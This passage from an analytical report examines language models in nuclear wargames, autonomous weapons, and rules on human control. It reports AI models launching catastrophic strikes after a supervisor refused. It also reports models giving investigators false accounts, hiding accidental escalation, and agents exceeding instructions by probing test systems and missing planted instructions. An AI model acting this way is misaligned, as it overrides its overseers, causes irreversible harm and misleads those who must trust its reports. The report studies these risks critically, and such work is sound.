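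GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most under a deadline. Excluding the game it played against itself, it reached the nuclear-strike level in one of four open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. If deadlines had no effect, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. In one game, it was behind on the last turn, wrote in its reasoning that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

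However, the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. In one, an enemy attack was imminent and success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would destroy the player's political system. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. This matters less for nuclear warning than it usually would, because a president responding to a real alarm would face both a deadline and a threat to the country's survival.

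Payne also added accidents. When a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the model whose action had changed learned that it was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and they caused both of GPT-5.2's full-scale nuclear wars. The model had chosen a final warning in one case and a campaign of limited strikes in the other.

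The prompts invited the models to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but none did, and opponents treated accidental escalation as deliberate. Some models reasoned that looking unpredictable would help them. A government that had launched a missile by mistake would have much stronger reasons to say so at once, so the models' silence may come from the rules of the game. The opponents' misreading is more worrying, because an adviser that treats every hostile act as intended would give poor advice after an unauthorised launch.

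### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far less nuclear use. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. About half concerned escalation, and the rest covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

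In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten conventional or nuclear force, or to use either. Every model chose to use nuclear force in under 2% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common. The combined rate of nuclear threats and use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate more often than any other model, but it also had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9%.

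A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, its answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options, so an officer who asked one of these questions only once could get either kind of advice.

The rate of nuclear threats or use also varied by country. Averaged over the eight models, it was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier than others, so this difference isn't necessarily bias. The rate rose by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, and by about four each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, when sentences were added saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike.

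Payne's 95% is a share of games and the benchmark's 2% is a share of single answers, which explains some of the gap between them. Payne's models made roughly 650 choices. By his figures, 28 choices at or above the nuclear-strike level came before a game's last turn and at most 42 more came on a last turn, so between 4% and 11% of all choices reached that level, including some threats. A model with a 2% chance of choosing a nuclear strike at each decision would have a 33% chance of choosing at least one over 20 independent decisions. A low rate per answer is therefore not reassuring if leaders would consult the model throughout a long crisis.

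### How much the test determines the answer

GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies and in a third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which presented a nuclear strike as a move in a board game. The model advised the only nuclear-armed country, which had one turn left. Launching guaranteed victory, and the enemy could not retaliate.

| Test of GPT-5.2 | Result |
|---|---|
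| Board game in which launching always wins (Touchent) | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language |
| Crisis game with a deadline (Payne) | Reached the nuclear-strike level in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Crisis game without a deadline (Payne) | Reached it in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Single questions about real countries (Jensen and colleagues) | Chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

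No single number in this table measures GPT-5.2's tendency to recommend nuclear war. Touchent's prompt presented the decision as a board game, where taking the winning move is good play, and it didn't mention civilians or any downside to launching. Touchent chose this format because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The format therefore removed some of the restraint that a real user might have encountered.

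Touchent's main finding is that some models' decisions to launch a nuclear strike depended on the language used. In a scenario where Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning, the model launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. The effect appeared in all three Claude models and in Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not in the other five models, which launched in most runs in every language. An instruction to do all its reasoning in English, which few officers would expect to matter, raised Sonnet's English launch rate from 40% to 93%.

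Users can also reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' wargame with one small model, Mistral-7B. Reducing the randomness of the model's output cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking it to write down ideas for de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%, and the share of games with nuclear actions fell from about six in ten to none.

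Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their experiment shows that fifty words of simple instructions can make a model more cautious, at least the one they tested. But they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so it is unclear whether the calmer advice was better. If a model is this sensitive to wording, a frightened officer's description of a crisis could also make it less cautious.

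Fiction doesn't always make a model more violent, so the possibility that the models treated the tests as fiction isn't enough reason to dismiss all these results. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, a 2025 simulation of agents competing for energy, GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials with the standard prompt and in 17% when the prompt called the task a game. Nobody could have predicted the direction of that change from Touchent's results.

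None of the nuclear studies has a human comparison group. Jensen and colleagues left one out because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a wide range of them. Without a human comparison, Payne's results cannot show whether his models were unusually warlike, since people playing for territory under the same rules might also have used nuclear weapons. Payne's 21 games are also too few for precise rates, and newer models have replaced the ones he tested. The benchmark has many answers but only 76 escalation scenarios, and each involves a single choice without showing what happens next.

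These studies therefore can't predict how often a current model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis, but they are good evidence that its advice could change with the wording, the language or the deadline, or when the same question is asked again.

### The case for using models in planning

Unstable advice can still be useful if planners have time to check it. Peters cites the 95% figure but still thinks models could help planners anticipate an enemy's reactions. In his example, the United States considers destroying a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. A model might estimate a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among several.

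Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use models if they can predict such reactions better than people can. This is hard to test, because there have been too few comparable wars to check whether events that a model rates at 10% happen more often than those it rates at 2%. Planners could still ask a model the same question hundreds of times with different wordings and assumptions. Comparing the answers would show which assumptions matter, and a strange answer might reveal a reaction the planners had overlooked.

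Other uses depend less on forecasting. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer giving data on Russian troop movements to a model and asking it for ways to deter an attack. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that AI could keep track of which targets other weapons had already destroyed, a task that would be very hard for people during a nuclear war. Payne suggests running thousands of simulated crises to look for weaknesses in a deterrent. In peacetime, a bad suggestion from any of these tools would mostly waste the planners' time.

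Peters also imagines a commander consulting a model after a Chinese nuclear attack, to find the American strike most likely to end the war. This proposal is much weaker. The commander would have little time to repeat the question or check the answer, and automation bias would make a confident recommendation harder to reject. The prompt would also describe a deadline and a threat to national survival, and GPT-5.2 became far more willing to use nuclear weapons when a scenario combined the two.

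### Acting after permission is refused

*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether a model will act without authority. The test has three stages and covers 14,400 simulations with 12 models.

The researchers wrote four scenarios. In two, the model commands a country's forces, either to make the country dominant or to resist an invasion. The other two take place in a biology laboratory. In each scenario, the model acts for up to 30 rounds, and its list of actions includes one catastrophic choice, such as a nuclear strike. A second model reports the results, which are mostly bad by design. The model under test has the authority to strike, and the prompt encourages it to ask a supervisor when unsure, but the supervisor always refuses. If the model strikes without asking, the supervisor investigates, and the model can admit the strike, deny it, give a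 vague answer or blame someone else.

Most models took the catastrophic action in between 13% and 99% of runs, depending on the model and scenario. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did so in the war scenarios. The share of catastrophic actions that a model took after asking for permission and being refused ranged from 0% to 80%. But the instructions still gave the model authority to strike, so in these cases it ignored a supervisor's answer more than it exceeded its formal powers. The simulation also required the model to keep choosing actions, and catastrophic choices fell sharply when the researchers added an option to stop.

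In a follow-up experiment, the instructions now required permission before the catastrophic action, and the supervisor either refused or gave no clear answer. Xu and colleagues ran this version only with GPT-4o, 1,000 times for each scenario and type of reply. The table shows how many runs still ended in the catastrophic action.

| What happened first | War (4,000 runs) | Laboratory (4,000 runs) |
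|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o did not ask for permission | 7 | 7 |
| It asked and got no clear answer | 8 | 2 |
| It asked and the supervisor refused | 3 | 1 |

GPT-4o broke the written rule in 28 of 8,000 runs, and acted against an explicit refusal in only four. The overall failure rate of 0.35% is much lower than summaries of the paper tend to suggest, but far too high for the rule to be the only barrier to a nuclear launch.

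GPT-4o acted in ten runs after an unclear answer and in four after a refusal. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, but a real one would matter because a machine cut off from its headquarters would also be waiting for an answer. In the invasion scenario with an unresponsive supervisor, the model broke the rule in ten of 1,000 runs. That happens to match the 1% error rate assumed earlier for 31 cut-off commanders, but copies of one model that received the same messages might well all make the same mistake.

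Stronger reasoning did not reliably make models behave better. Among ordinary models, those with better scores on a reasoning test took the catastrophic action less often, but the four models trained to reason at length before answering, including OpenAI's o1, took it unusually often. Models with better reasoning scores also launched more strikes after a refusal and gave the investigator more false answers. Only 12 models were tested, and they differed in many other ways, so the results can't show that reasoning caused the behaviour. They are still a good reason not to assume that a more capable model will be more obedient.

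All 12 models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Passing the same test would not prove that a newer model is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares the problem with inspections under a Cold War missile treaty. Inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same, but no comparable measurement can show that a model will not escalate.

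### Agents that exceed their instructions

Newer models still exceed their instructions, even in ordinary office work. In *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in simulated workplaces, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent email filters when asked for a one-time clean-up. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to lock down sensitive files, also removed public access to a blog draft that was meant to be public.

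Agents in *ClawsBench* also probed the computer systems that ran the test, for instance by trying to get into databases. Some tasks contained planted instructions, and in 7,224 runs only one agent explicitly recognised them as a trick. The others that did not follow the instructions had never reached them. Failing to recognise planted instructions is a more serious weakness for military use than creating unnecessary email filters, because an agent in a command system would have to know who is entitled to give it orders.

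In the break-ins that Biddle mentions, OpenAI's and Anthropic's software reached the networks of real companies during testing. A test can also go wrong if testers tell an agent that it is in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connects it to the internet. The agent might then attack a real network as if it were part of the exercise. A model's behaviour in a wargame can therefore matter even if the model treats the game as fiction, because it could treat a real situation as fiction too. In 1979, simulated data on NORAD's screens was mistaken for a real attack. An agent that has run hundreds of exercises might make the opposite mistake and treat a real order or target as simulated.

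An agent that deletes too much or attacks the wrong network in this way misjudges the limits of a legitimate task. It is closer to a crew that interprets its orders too broadly than to one that mutinies.

These findings cannot be used to estimate the probability of a military launch. The tasks in *ClawsBench* are designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, and the rate of real break-ins cannot be calculated without knowing how many tasks agents carried out in total. An agent often needs only a network connection to reach a poorly protected system on the internet, whereas an American nuclear launch requires valid codes and action by several people. Conventional weapons may have fewer barriers, but their software and permissions also differ from those of a coding agent.

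A more relevant experiment would put a current model in a realistic military exercise, withhold permission to fire, and then cut its link to headquarters. No public study appears to have done this.

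## Automated weapons that lose contact or react to one another

Uncrewed weapons already in service sometimes have to act without contact with headquarters, usually by following a few preset rules. Engineers call the loss of communication with the operator a lost link. Suppose an armed drone is flying towards a radar truck that its operator has selected, and the enemy jams the radio link when the drone is ten kilometres away. The drone's next action depends on a choice the operator or the engineers made before take-off.

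| Preset response | What can go wrong | Who has authorised an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | Navigation fails, or the enemy follows the drone home | No attack |
| Circle and wait | The fuel runs out, so the drone needs a further rule | No attack |
| Abort by landing or crashing | The drone falls on bystanders or into enemy hands | No attack |
| Continue to the approved target | The truck has moved, or the operator has tried to cancel | The operator, before the jamming |
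| Choose a new target | The software picks the wrong object | Nobody, unless a commander permitted it in advance |

A weapon that returns, waits or aborts when it loses contact gives up its mission, which is why an enemy jams the link. These responses can still fail. In 2009 the US Air Force shot down its own Reaper drone, which was flying towards the Afghan border after its operators lost control of it. In 2010 a Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone strayed into restricted airspace near Washington because a software fault kept it from returning to base.

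If the drone continues to the truck after a ceasefire, this is unwanted delegated action, because the operator approved the attack. The longer the drone can fly, the more likely this becomes. If there were a 2% chance each hour of something happening that would make the operator cancel, a missile that flies for 30 seconds would have about a 0.02% chance of carrying out an outdated order, and a drone that circles for six hours would have an 11% chance.

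Choosing a new target is the response to lost contact most likely to become unauthorised action. A commander who knowingly switches on this mode has delegated authority to a machine, much as Iran delegated it to provincial officers. But if the commander expected the drone to return, and a software update or a wrong setting made it choose a new target instead, nobody with authority has permitted the attack.

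### What American policy says about lost links

The main U.S. rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this does not require a person to approve each attack.

In the 2012 version, the U.S. Department of Defense explicitly required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to make sure that, with "degraded or lost communications", a weapon would not attack targets that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The 2023 version has no equivalent sentence. It mentions communications only in its glossary, which lists "communications degradation" and "jamming" among the causes of the failures that designers must make less likely and less harmful.

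The directive now covers this problem with a more general rule, which requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". A jammed weapon cannot obtain input, so it must stop when it reaches those limits, but the directive allows it to continue until then.

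Dropping the 2012 rule probably matters less than it seems, because a weapon that picks its own targets after losing its link is autonomous by the directive's definition. Three senior officials normally have to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this review if there is an urgent military need.

The more important change concerns autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. Some that defend bases, ships or vehicles and fire only at objects such as missiles and aircraft are exempt from senior review. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version of the policy, notes in the commentary *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the old exemption covered only weapons alongside people, who could shut them down by hand. The 2023 exemption also covers weapons that people supervise from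 elsewhere, including those on uncrewed ships. If an enemy jams the link to such a ship, the supervisor can no longer stop its weapons.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). No new version appears to have been made public by early December, three months after the deadline. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning, by its definition, that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. Nobody can do either over a jammed link, so the new directive will need to specify whether limits set before launch are enough to meet this requirement.

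Other policy is moving towards more autonomy. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026 refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The Pentagon also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin work by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

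*Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the revised directive should treat software that combines sensor data and chooses targets as a weapon system, even if a separate drone delivers the explosive. This would close a gap, because the directive's limits on weapons that lose contact are of little use if a drone attacks its assigned target but unreviewed software chose that target. It is hard to tell how well even the present reviews work, because the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through them (DefenseScoop, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and few waivers when the directive came out.

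### Why jamming in Ukraine encourages autonomy

The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, and described Russian jamming as a major cause. Small attack drones are especially vulnerable to losing their operator's signal near their targets, because they fly low, where hills and buildings block the signal, and enemy jammers are close by.

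Engineers responded by automating the last part of the flight. The operator picks out a vehicle on the video feed, and software follows its image and steers the drone into it without a radio link. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about seven manually flown drones for each hit, but only one or two with the software. These figures come from wartime reports, not controlled trials, but even a much smaller improvement would justify adding a cheap computer to each drone.

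This kind of guidance is an example of continuing to an approved target. Some drones can do more than that. The maker of Ukraine's Saker Scout told New Scientist in 2023 that the drone had attacked targets without human oversight on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that could search for and select targets by itself. That description comes from Russia's enemy, and a captured computer is better evidence of what a drone can do than of how its crews use it.

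Armies can counter jamming without letting drones choose their own targets. Both sides also fly drones that unreel a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries video and commands and is immune to radio jamming. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it lets the operator stay in control until impact. Each of these drones still needs its own pilot to steer it constantly, which gives armies another reason to want autonomy.

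### One false detection and 24 missiles

An error can grow much larger when both sides' weapons are automated than when only one side's are. Suppose that two countries, Blue and Red, each have a group of uncrewed boats, 15 kilometres apart on opposite sides of a strait. Each group carries 12 missiles, which take 50 seconds to cross. Both groups follow the same rule: within five seconds of detecting an enemy missile, fire two at the boats that launched it.

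| Time | Event | Missiles fired so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Blue's radar mistakes a flock of birds for one Red missile | 0 |
| 5 seconds | Blue fires two missiles | 2 |
| 10 seconds | Red correctly detects both and fires four | 6 |
| 15 seconds | Blue correctly detects all four and fires eight | 14 |
| 20 seconds | Red fires its last eight | 22 |
| 25 seconds | Blue fires its last two | 24 |
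| 55 seconds | The first missiles arrive | 24 |

Only the first detection is wrong. After that, Red and Blue both detect real missiles and follow their rules correctly. Better sensors on Red's boats would not help, because they would detect Blue's missiles even more reliably.

Raising the detection threshold on Blue's radar, or requiring a second type of sensor to confirm the detection, could have prevented the first shot. Neither would stop the exchange afterwards, because by then the missiles are real and every sensor confirms them.

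A delay works if it is long enough to reveal the mistake. If Blue had to wait 60 seconds before firing at Red's boats, the imaginary missile would not arrive and Blue would hold its fire. NORAD learned that its 1962 warning about Tampa was false when no missile arrived. A ten-second delay would only slow the same exchange, unless a person used the time to intervene. With the longer delay, Blue might lose some boats before replying to a real attack, but that is easier to accept when nobody is aboard.

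A limit on automatic replies is the most dependable of these measures because it works even if nobody discovers the error. If each side could fire only two missiles without a person's approval, the automatic exchange would end after four missiles.

More generally, let *r* be the average number of missiles that each missile provokes. If *r* is below one, a single mistaken shot leads on average to a total of

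1 / (1 − *r*)

missiles, including the first. At *r* = 0.5 the total is two, and at *r* = 0.9 it is ten. At one or above, the exchange can continue until somebody intervenes or the missiles run out. Blue and Red fired two missiles for each one they detected, so *r* was 2.

If the two sides have different rules, the risk of a runaway exchange depends on the product of the average number of missiles each fires per incoming missile. Suppose Blue detects 90% of missiles and fires two in reply to each one it detects, for an average of 1.8, while Red fires an average of only 0.3. The product is 0.54, so each side's salvo is on average about half as large as its previous one, and the exchange dies out. A country can therefore make a runaway exchange less likely by restraining its own systems, even if its enemy's rules are reckless and secret.

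### The flash crash and the flash war

Scharre called such a runaway exchange a "flash war" in his book *Army of None* (2018), by analogy with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. That afternoon an investor started a program to sell futures contracts worth $4.1 billion, at a pace tied to trading volume and regardless of price. High-frequency traders' software then passed contracts rapidly back and forth. According to American regulators, in one 14-second stretch these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. The extra volume made the selling program sell faster. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was about 9% down on the day.

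The analogy is useful because the damage came from how the programs' rules interacted, and no program had to malfunction. Trading firms, like armies, keep their programs secret from one another, so nobody could test the combination beforehand. Deception may also have contributed, since Navinder Sarao, a British trader later convicted in the United States, was placing large fake orders that day.

The ending is where the analogy fails. At 2:45 p.m. the Chicago exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Two countries at war have no shared authority that can freeze both sides' weapons, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards. (Rivals could negotiate limits in advance, but each would have to trust the other's software to observe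 them.)

In other ways, automated escalation is more limited in war than in a market. Missiles and drones take time to travel and boats have to return to port to reload, whereas a trading program can place another order within milliseconds. Travel time slowed the exchange less than it might seem in the Blue and Red example, because each side reacted to launches rather than impacts. All 24 missiles were in the air half a minute before the first one landed. The exchange stopped when the missiles ran out, and bringing up more would probably take hours.

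A flash battle is therefore easier to imagine than a flash war. The greater danger comes in the following hours, when each government learns that the other has fired a dozen missiles and must decide whether the launch was deliberate. In Payne's simulated crises, language models treated their opponents' accidents as intentional. Kempkey and colleagues suggest that autonomous systems and shorter decision times also make it harder for great powers to restrain the smaller countries and armed groups they support. This is plausible, but they have not tested it, and outside powers might still have time to intervene after the first exchange.

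### Wargames with automated forces

In 2020 Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND published the best-known wargame on this problem, in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players managed a future crisis in East Asia in which both the American-led side and China had advanced autonomous forces. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems.

The speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that players had not intended. Players also signalled resolve by giving their forces more autonomy, which is worrying because it makes an accidental exchange more likely. An opponent may not notice the signal, because a boat in automatic mode looks the same as one under human control until it fires. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

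The wargame shows that this kind of accident is possible, but not how likely it is. It was an exploratory exercise with no matching game in which people made every decision, so nobody can say how much of the escalation came from automation. The game's designers also had to decide how the imaginary weapons would behave.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, ran more controlled games and reported them in *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He varied whether the aircraft an enemy shot down was crewed, and players responded less forcefully when it was a drone. This result fits a real case from June 2019, when President Trump called off a retaliatory strike after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. He said the strike would have killed about 150 people, which was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

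Lin-Greenberg's result is reassuring about uncrewed forces only if people decide how to respond. Trump could weigh 150 lives against a drone, but the rule in the Blue and Red example could not. More recent public experiments, including Payne's, have mostly put language models in the role of national leaders. None appears to have connected two realistic automated weapon systems and measured how often a false detection leads to an exchange of fire.

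### Intercepting a missile and striking its launcher

Some defences have to be automatic because people are too slow. A ship with a radar 20 metres above the water can't detect a missile flying at a height of ten metres until it is about 31 kilometres away, because the curve of the Earth hides it. At 850 metres per second, roughly two and a half times the speed of sound, the missile then arrives in 37 seconds. If the crew took 20 seconds to decide, the ship would have 17 seconds left to destroy it. The ship's last defence, a gun with a range of 1.5 kilometres, would have less than two seconds to fire.

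An incoming missile leaves so little time that shooting at it automatically is justified. This doesn't justify automatically attacking whoever launched it, because destroying the launcher won't stop a missile already in flight. There may be good military reasons to hit the launcher before it fires again, but a person usually has more time to make that decision.

An interceptor fired at a nonexistent missile also usually does no more than waste ammunition, although the Patriot shootdowns show that it can kill friendly aircrew. A missile fired at a supposed launcher, by contrast, attacks another country's forces and gives that country a reason to retaliate. If Blue's and Red's boats had been free to shoot down missiles automatically but not to fire at each other's boats, Blue would have wasted an interceptor or two on the birds and Red would have had no attack to answer.

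Directive 3000.09 partly follows this distinction. Its exemption for supervised weapons defending bases and crewed ships covers only those used "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". Scharre notes that these words are missing from the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Read literally, that second exemption could cover an automatic strike on a launcher that threatens a drone boat. The weapon would still need testing and a legal review, and the Pentagon may interpret the exemption more narrowly. Even so, the Pentagon could easily add the missing words in the overdue update.

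### What is public about Golden Dome

President Trump started Golden Dome, a programme to defend the whole United States against missiles, with an executive order in January 2025. Plans include interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles in their boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while their motors are still burning.

Intercepting a missile in its boost phase leaves very little time for a human decision. Suppose the missile's motors burn for 180 seconds, satellites need 45 seconds to detect and track it, and an interceptor needs 100 seconds to reach it. Only 35 seconds would remain to decide. In Blair's timeline, warning teams report their confidence in an attack a minute after these motors would have burned out. Boost-phase defence would therefore need either a much faster human procedure or advance permission to fire automatically.

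No public document appears to specify which arrangement Golden Dome will use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026, in a report carried by NDTV, that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but did not specify whether these include firing an interceptor.

A mistaken boost-phase shot would be much less dangerous than a mistaken nuclear launch, but it could still destroy a peaceful space rocket, possibly one carrying a crew. Software might misjudge a launch like that of Norway's research rocket in 1995. Russia or China might also see the sudden firing of orbital interceptors as the start of an attack on their satellites.

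The 2025 order covers attack as well as interception. It called for boost-phase interceptors and for ways to defeat missiles "prior to launch", which would mean acting against launchers or their command systems on another country's territory. An automated pre-launch strike would rely on a prediction that the enemy was about to fire, which is far less certain than detecting a missile in flight. Nothing public suggests that the United States plans to automate such strikes, but a promise that "missile defence" will be automatic would be too vague to rule them out.

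### Automatic replies to cyberattacks

Defenders of computer networks may have as little time to respond as a ship's crew. The security company CrowdStrike reported that the fastest criminal intruder it saw in 2024 took 51 seconds to move from the first hacked computer to another. Security software already disconnects infected machines and blocks suspicious traffic without human approval. A false alarm can shut down a hospital or a headquarters, but the harm mostly stays within the defender's own network, and staff can usually reverse it.

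Breaking into the attacker's computers in return is much riskier. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor who leaked secret American documents, told Wired in 2014 that a National Security Agency programme called MonsterMind would automatically block foreign cyberattacks and could strike back without human involvement. He pointed out that attackers often route their traffic through other countries, so an automatic counterattack could hit an innocent country. The agency did not confirm his account, and no public evidence shows that it ever used such a system to retaliate.

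Automated cyber retaliation is the case here that most resembles the flash crash. Attacks cross the world in a fraction of a second and software can keep repeating them, so neither distance nor a lack of ammunition would stop an exchange. An intruder can also make an attack appear to come from a chosen third party, so that the victim's software retaliates against that party. Directive 3000.09's senior reviews and limits on time and area do not apply to autonomous cyber capabilities, although other rules, some of them classified, may.

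## Safeguards and what each one prevents

Limits on flight time, area and automatic fire can contain a weapon that has lost contact or is reacting to a mistake, but they do nothing about a president who believes a false warning. Other safeguards have gaps too. Several are much better at preventing one of the two dangers, action without a current order and retaliation for a false warning, than the other. The table leaves out codes, locks and the two-person rule, which mainly stop rogue crews.

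| Safeguard | Against action without a current order | Against retaliation for a false warning | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivable communications | Strong: orders and cancellations still arrive | Some help: leaders who can give orders later have less reason to hurry | The same links would carry a mistaken order |
| Limits on delegation | Strong: fewer people can act alone | None if the leader gives the order | Nobody may retaliate if the leaders die |
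| Independent sensors | Some help: commanders can check whether the capital was hit | Strong | Shared software faults, and harmless rockets that sensors detect correctly |
| Longer decision time | Some help: a commander who can wait may regain contact | Strong | An attack may destroy missiles or kill leaders first |
| Technical barriers between AI output and launch | Stop software, but not people who hold codes | Stop an automatic launch, but not a leader whom software has misled | A barrier may block a valid order |
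| Fail-safe reviews | Can find outdated instructions and missing locks | Can find faulty displays and shared weak points | Faults nobody looked for, and later software updates |
| Crisis hotlines | Let a government say that it did not order an attack | Let a government ask about a warning | The other side may not believe the answer |

### Reaching commanders and limiting what they may do

In the earlier example, 31 cut-off commanders each had a 1% chance of using force wrongly, so the chance of at least one wrongful attack was 27%. If a backup radio network still reached 28 of them, and they obeyed the orders sent over it, the chance would fall to about 3%. The backup has to use different equipment from the main network, or one attack could disable both.

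Limits on delegation have a more serious drawback. Suppose commanders are grouped into 15 pairs, and neither member of a pair may fire unless the other agrees. If their errors are independent, this rule cuts the chance of a wrongful attack from 27% to 0.15%. But it also cuts the chance of justified retaliation after the leaders' deaths from 96% to 14%, if each commander again has a 10% chance of surviving and correctly deciding to fire. The rule is also weak against shared mistakes. If a false report of the capital's destruction reaches everyone and gives each commander a 30% chance of firing, there is a 76% chance that at least one pair will agree to fire.

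Narrower permissions sacrifice less deterrence. Iran could have told its provincial commands which countries not to attack without a new order. If the strike on the Omani port of Duqm in March 2026 was a local decision, such a rule might have prevented it while leaving Iran free to fire at Israel and American bases. A time limit on the permission would help when a unit hasn't heard about a ceasefire, although the unit could still act during its first hours of isolation.

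### Seven national promises of human control

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists commitments by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea.

| Country | Central wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | National report, May 2026 |
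| Russia | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | National report, May 2026 (unofficial translation) |
| China | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | White paper, November 2025 |
| Britain | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Defence AI strategy, June 2022 |
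| France | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions | Joint paper with Britain and the United States, August 2022; cited in its 2026 national report |
| India | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Statement in Geneva, February 2026 |
| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Submission on a UN resolution of December 2024 |

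The 2022 joint paper is the most demanding, because it covers the information behind a decision as well as the decision. The 2026 American report keeps "informing and executing" and adds "in all cases", but drops "all actions critical to". That might weaken the promise, since one person somewhere in the process could be enough to satisfy it.

American law is narrower. Under section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025, AI should not undermine the requirement for "positive human actions" when the military executes a president's nuclear decision. The provision covers carrying out an order, but not the warning or advice that led to it.

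In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, describes this as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions and suggests extending it to every nuclear-armed state. The statement is narrower than that, since it still allows AI to supply the evidence, options and recommendation for that decision.

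Some governments also disagree about the terms. Pakistan supports "meaningful human control", but in December 2024 Russia opposed using that phrase in international agreements because international law does not clearly define it. The objection is reasonable, though Russia's own phrase, "decisive role", is no clearer.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as adding that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". It also quotes China's state news agency, Xinhua, which reported that Xi spoke of keeping AI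 under human control in general. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. It covers more than nuclear weapons, but "major" could exclude the small automated attacks that might start a larger exchange.

### Launches that would keep the promises

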